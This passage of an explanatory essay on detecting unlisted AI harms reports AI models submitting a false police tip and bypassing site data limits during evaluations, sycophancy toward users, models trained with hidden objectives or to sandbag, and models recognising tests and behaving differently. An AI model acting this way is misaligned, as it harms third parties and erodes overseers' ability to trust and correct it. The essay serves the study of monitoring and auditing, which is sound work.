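The Norwegian result weakens the case for a large loss of skill but does not rule one out. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The AI also did not significantly change what these doctors found while they used it, so they may never have relied on it. Among the less experienced doctors, three performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

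People worried about deskilling long before these studies, but the 2026 review found direct evidence of it in medicine in only one study, the Polish one. Measuring it requires no new technology, only a record of how people performed before the AI arrived and a test of how they perform with it switched off. As more clinics adopt the software, a baseline will become harder to find because fewer doctors will never have used it. Loss of skill is also absent from the main lists of hazards that frontier developers test for.

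### Actions on real websites

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models did things on real websites that they should not have done, such as submitting a sensitive form and getting around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world effects.

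Developers already list loss of control as a hazard, so this kind of behaviour was not broadly surprising. Unusually, some of it happened during the tests themselves. In July, Anthropic had a model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site, where the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was among the site's spam and never reached investigators.

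The model submitted the tip on 18 July. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. Another incident, in April, went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Rep. Casar. Anthropic began to review its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

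Anthropic could find these incidents because it had kept transcripts, but the transcripts were of little use until somebody examined them. NASA's satellite data on the ozone hole similarly went unprocessed for about nine months. Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), and says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

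### Were these harms already known?

Researchers had observed most of these problems before they appeared in products. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, found that five leading AI assistants flattered their users, and that people sometimes preferred a flattering answer to a correct one. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the simple chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was disturbed by how readily people confided in it.

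This makes the record of AI so far look more like that of lead than that of CFCs. The warning about flattery was even better than the one about lead, because Sharma and colleagues had described specifically how users' approval leads to flattery, while critics of leaded gasoline had foreseen the harm only in broad terms. In April 2025, OpenAI needed a sycophancy test that could stop a release, and it could have built one from published research.

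Most of AI's unmeasured harms may not be of this kind. People find a harm sooner if they already have a name for it, so the first harms found will tend to be familiar ones. Researchers found emergent misalignment, the least expected of the five, only because they happened to ask a coding model about its values.

Researchers have also had little time to find any such harm. By November 2026, ChatGPT had been available for four years. Nobody had measured leaded gasoline's effect on children's intelligence four years after it went on sale, or linked CFC-12 to the ozone layer four years after its production began.

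## How could AI harms that nobody has listed be detected?

Scientists and regulators have caught unlisted chemical harms in four main ways. They restrict substances that last and spread, measure the environment routinely, expose animals or volunteers under controlled conditions, and examine the whole animal for anything unusual. AI researchers have their own versions of these four methods and have used some of them to find things that nobody was testing for.

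### Screening by size, reach and reversibility

The usual way to single out an AI model without naming a harm is to count the arithmetic operations used to train it. A common estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text a model learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, so this model's developer would have extra duties in Europe. California's SB 53 would not apply to this model because it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

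A compute threshold is easy to apply because a developer can work out a model's training compute before training begins. But compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, whereas a chemical's persistence helps predict how much of it people will eventually be exposed to. For example, the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users changed the last stage of training, so the model would have been on the same side of a compute threshold before and after the update.

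The number of users is closer to a measure of exposure, and the EU law lets regulators consider it, along with a model's autonomy. Autonomy matters because a model that acts without approval can do damage before anyone reads its output. Reversibility is the best match for atmospheric lifetime. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but once it publishes the model's parameters, or weights, anyone can keep a copy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls the spread of such risks irreversible. It estimates that open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

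Staged release limits how many people an update can harm while the developer looks for problems. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week, and the product has 800 million weekly users. Releasing it to everyone at once would harm 8,000 people in the first week, while releasing it to 1 percent of users would harm 80.

That 1 percent is still 8 million people, enough to reveal quite small effects, whereas the tests of CFC-12 used three guinea pigs per exposure. Suppose that 70 users in 100,000 show signs of mania in an ordinary week and the update raises this to 77. The developer would need about 2.4 million people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, assuming it could identify every case.

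The Singapore document recommends this kind of gradual rollout for effects on mental health and compares it to a clinical trial. A gradual rollout would not detect every harm. A one-week trial misses damage that takes a year to appear, and OpenAI's trial of the flattering update failed because it measured whether users liked the model. Some effects may also appear only when nearly everyone uses a product. The 1925 study of leaded gasoline had the same problem.

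### Monitoring conversations

Every exchange with a hosted model passes through the company's computers, so AI developers have a record of use that chemical companies never had. Reading it all would take too many people and invade users' privacy. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic uses AI to do most of the reading:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
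2. A program groups similar summaries into clusters and drops those that come from too few people.
3. A model gives each remaining cluster a title and a description.
4. A model checks the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.
5. Analysts browse the clusters, from broad themes down to narrow ones.

Analysts using Clio do not have to decide in advance what to look for. When the team tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known subjects, the system put 94 percent in the right category. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

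Clio has found misuse that no single conversation would have revealed. In one case, many accounts were asking for search keywords on the same subject. Each request was harmless on its own, but the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation. Anthropic also ran Clio after releasing a model that could operate a computer, and in the months before the 2024 US election, because it expected to have missed some risks. Most of the election activity Anthropic then removed was ordinary campaign work, which its rules already prohibited. Enforcing those rules was useful, but these results are weak evidence that Clio finds new kinds of harm.

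Privacy protection also makes the system less able to detect rare patterns. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from such summaries, gives the example of dropping every cluster with fewer than 50 conversations. Under that rule, analysts would not see a pattern that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, because it would appear only about ten times in a sample of 100,000. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum size and can trace results to individual accounts. That makes rare patterns easier to find but protects privacy less.

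The larger limitation is that a conversation does not show what happens afterwards. On Election Day in November 2026, about 10 percent of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). People were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in obscure contests, such as judicial races. But the records cannot show how anyone voted or whether Claude changed the result.

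In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to search 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, a harm they had defined beforehand. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is uncertain, partly because the mix of people sending in ratings may have changed. Users rated these cases higher than the average conversation, so a company that watched only its approval ratings would not have detected the problem.

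### An alarm that could have rung in October 2024

Outsiders can also monitor AI by using what people say in public. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Their program works out the main themes from the posts themselves. It raises an alert if a theme grows significantly and derives new themes when the old ones no longer describe the posts well.

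Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, and about feeling attached to it, became more common soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The method would have raised an alert about therapy on 29 October 2024, six months before the flattering update made GPT-4o's behaviour a public issue. OpenAI had no standard test for emotional dependence until the autumn of 2025.

This is the best evidence so far that monitoring can find an AI harm before anyone has listed it, but Dai and colleagues chose to track therapy because they already knew that it had become important. Posts thanking ChatGPT would have set off an alert at about the same time, and the researchers doubt that anyone would have seen this as a warning. The categories also had to be recent, because the themes that the program derived in March 2023 would never have set off an alert. Chemists missed the rise of CFC-113a for a similar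 reason.

Reddit posts can mislead because the site's users are younger and more often male than the public, and people post about what seems new or upsetting. Counts of ordinary use can also mislead. In an OpenAI study, 1.9 percent of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship and emotional matters, but when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30 percent of the complaints on the forum involved emotional engagement.

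### Incident reports and surveys

Some laws now require developers to report accidents. SB 53 gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm. Such reports can reveal a pattern that no single company would see. But someone must first recognise an event as an incident and connect it with AI, so reporting would miss harms that involve no distinct event, such as a chatbot making millions of people slightly lonelier.

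Surveys can detect effects of that kind. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) covers about 2,000 Claude users and finds that their wellbeing was more closely related to how they approached AI than to how much they used it. An AI interviewer questioned users in 159 countries for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Both projects included only Claude users, so neither can show how users differ from everyone else. The survey that linked blood lead with gasoline sampled the whole American population and continued for years. A comparable survey of AI would include people who never use it, and its designers would measure sleep, friendships, work and reasoning without assuming which of these AI affects.

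### Trials that change how people use AI

Surveys cannot separate what AI does to people from what leads them to use it. Randomised trials can help because investigators decide who uses what. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of chatbots, run by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Researchers asked 981 adults to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of using the chatbot (typing, talking to a neutral voice or talking to a more expressive one) with three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or on any subject the person liked).

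The team chose four outcomes: loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) explains that the team registered its questions in advance, which kept it from picking out the most striking result afterwards.

After adjustment for time spent, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot at the end than those who typed, but these advantages shrank or disappeared among heavy users. People assigned personal subjects ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than those who chose freely. Across all groups, loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly.

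The trial had no group without a chatbot, so these overall changes could have come from the season or the holidays. People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, but they had chosen how long to talk, so the loneliness may have come first. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, so the trial gives little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

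Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, created the missing group by randomly assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Compared with the one-day group, those who stopped for 14 days became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they went back to using AI.

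The effect was small. The likely explanation is that participants asked other people for help when they stopped using AI, since 84 percent had used it mainly to get work done and not for company. A safety test that examined only ChatGPT's answers could not have found the effect, because the answers might all have been good. But the participants knew which group they were in and may have made an extra effort to see friends. A two-week break also cannot show what years of use do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that research on AI and mental health still lacks long-term studies.

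### Searching a model for hidden flaws

Automated auditing looks for anything unusual in a model's behaviour, much as investigators examined whole rabbit fetuses when testing TFA. Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one model as an auditor to invent situations and hold long conversations with the model under test. Another model, the judge, scores the transcripts for deception, flattery and other bad behaviour. Petri can try far more situations than a person could, and Anthropic has used it on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

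The auditor still needs somewhere to start. The current version of Petri has more than 170 built-in opening instructions, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. These instructions are themselves a list, and the auditor is likely to search most thoroughly near the subjects on it.

Researchers test how well such searches work by planting a flaw and asking someone else to find it. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment with a model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Four teams examined the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. The fourth team could only chat with the model, while the others could also study its internal workings and training data.

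In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) applied the idea on a larger scale. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to disclose them. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each attempt ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right.

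| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and Petri's transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and a helper model that writes many openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and a tool that pushes the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Petri did worse than plain chat overall but was better at finding some behaviours. With Petri, the investigator succeeded in 41 of 64 attempts to identify models that gave in to users too readily, compared with 17 with chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute Petri's weak overall result to its built-in openings, which dealt largely with high-stakes sabotage in the version they used.

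Planted flaws serve the same purpose in these experiments as the workers from dusty lead factories did in the 1925 study. They show whether a method can detect a problem that is known to exist, but not whether it would find a flaw that arose in ordinary training. The best tool found the planted behaviour in more than 80 percent of attempts when models had learned it from written descriptions, but it helped much less when they had learned it from examples. Flaws that arise in ordinary training are probably more like those learned from examples.

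The success rates also leave out many false alarms. With ten guesses per attempt, most guesses are wrong even when the investigator succeeds, and a real audit would have no answer key to show which are right. Every model in AuditBench had a flaw, so the results do not show how often an investigator would report a flaw in a sound model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a blind exercise about models that deliberately underperform, included sound models, and the testers could not reliably tell them from the underperforming ones.

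False alarms cost money and can lead staff to ignore warnings. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's existing filters had flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters as harmful. For this reason, the company does not ban accounts based on a Clio cluster alone.

### Who can look?

Outside evaluators usually see less than the developer. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some now get days instead of weeks with a new model, through a connection that limits how many questions they can ask. Companies give this access voluntarily, so they may not invite back a tester who causes trouble. Alice Hamilton wanted a public study of leaded gasoline for a similar reason.

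In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups each use Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio, to study about 250,000 conversations. The groups chose their own questions and could publish findings that the company disliked. A Stanford team found that more than half of the conversations it studied involved consequential tasks, such as legal or financial questions, although earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves.

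The researchers saw only categories and percentages, not the conversations. If they worded a question badly, the tool could sort conversations into misleading categories, and nobody could read the originals to catch the mistake. Anthropic (2026) also found the project slow and expensive, mainly because of the privacy reviews, and has not yet decided how far to expand it. Letting researchers read the conversations would help them check the results, but users did not write their messages for researchers. As a compromise, researchers could ask some users to donate their conversations, though people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

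### The shrinking baseline

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't would give results that are hard to interpret. More than a billion people now use AI, and the Singapore document cites an estimate that 6.8 billion do not. The document also puts the number of people without internet access at 3.7 billion, more than half of the non-users, and these people differ from AI users in income, education and much else. Non-users in rich countries are more similar to users, but they read text that AI wrote, and their colleagues, teachers and doctors use it.

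An effect is much harder to detect when the comparison group is also partly exposed. Suppose that heavy AI use lowers scores on a reasoning test by 4 points, and that the scores vary as much as IQ scores do. As with lead, a study with an unexposed comparison group then needs about 220 people in each group. If the comparison group has three-quarters of the exposure, and the effect is proportional to exposure, the groups differ by only 1 point. Detecting that difference takes 16 times as many people, or about 3,500 in each group.

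Researchers who want to know whether AI has changed how people write need samples from before November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Later samples contain unknown amounts of AI writing, and detection software makes mistakes. Libraries and schools could therefore keep dated collections of older essays, letters and web pages, as the staff at Cape Grim keep tanks of old air.

Developers could also preserve old models, along with the instructions and tools that each one used. When someone discovers a new problem, researchers could test earlier models to find out when it began. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. But stored weights are of little use to science unless outsiders can run them.

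The most urgent task is to measure people before they start using AI for a particular purpose, because nobody can do this afterwards. Hospitals could measure their doctors' work, and schools their pupils' writing. If a health service plans to equip 40 clinics with AI over two years, it could choose their order at random, so that the clinics still waiting can be fairly compared with those that have started. This delays the benefits for some patients, but the service could not equip every clinic on the first day anyway.

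### How far does the comparison with chemicals hold?

Harms from AI are in some ways easier to detect and stop than harms from chemicals. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o, whereas CFC-12 stays in the air for about a century. A developer can also give two versions of a model to similar users, compare the results within days and read logs of exactly what each version wrote.

Withdrawing a model does not undo all its effects, however. A user who has lost a skill must learn it again, and text that the model wrote stays on the web. Users may also resist its withdrawal. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, so many objected that OpenAI brought the old model back for paying customers.

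Companies replace chatbots quickly, which helps to limit harm but makes the harm harder to study. The OpenAI and MIT trial appeared in March 2025, the update that made GPT-4o more flattering came in April, and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August. A five-year study of a chatbot would cover a long series of different products, whereas research on CFC-12 from 1930 still applies to the same chemical. Investigators can partly address this by studying features that many models share, such as flattery or a human-sounding voice.

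Unlike chemicals, AI models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 often remarked that it was probably in a test, and concluded that its own results were not reliable evidence of how the model would otherwise behave. More realistic tests help. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri, an auditing tool, real instructions, tools and code from products in use. Its score on a measure of how well audits pass for real use rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent, so most audits were still recognisable. Monitoring ordinary use avoids much of this problem, because the people talking to the model are real.

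A dose of AI is also hard to define. Doctors can measure the lead in a child's blood, but an hour with a chatbot might be spent debugging code or discussing suicide. Isotopes helped chemists trace lead to gasoline, but a lonely evening or a weaker essay has no similar marker linking it to AI. Phones, the economy and changes in schooling affect people at the same time. A trial can separate these causes for individual users, but nobody can randomly assign AI to whole societies. Researchers can instead compare places that adopted AI at different times, as they could with places that phased out leaded gasoline at different times.
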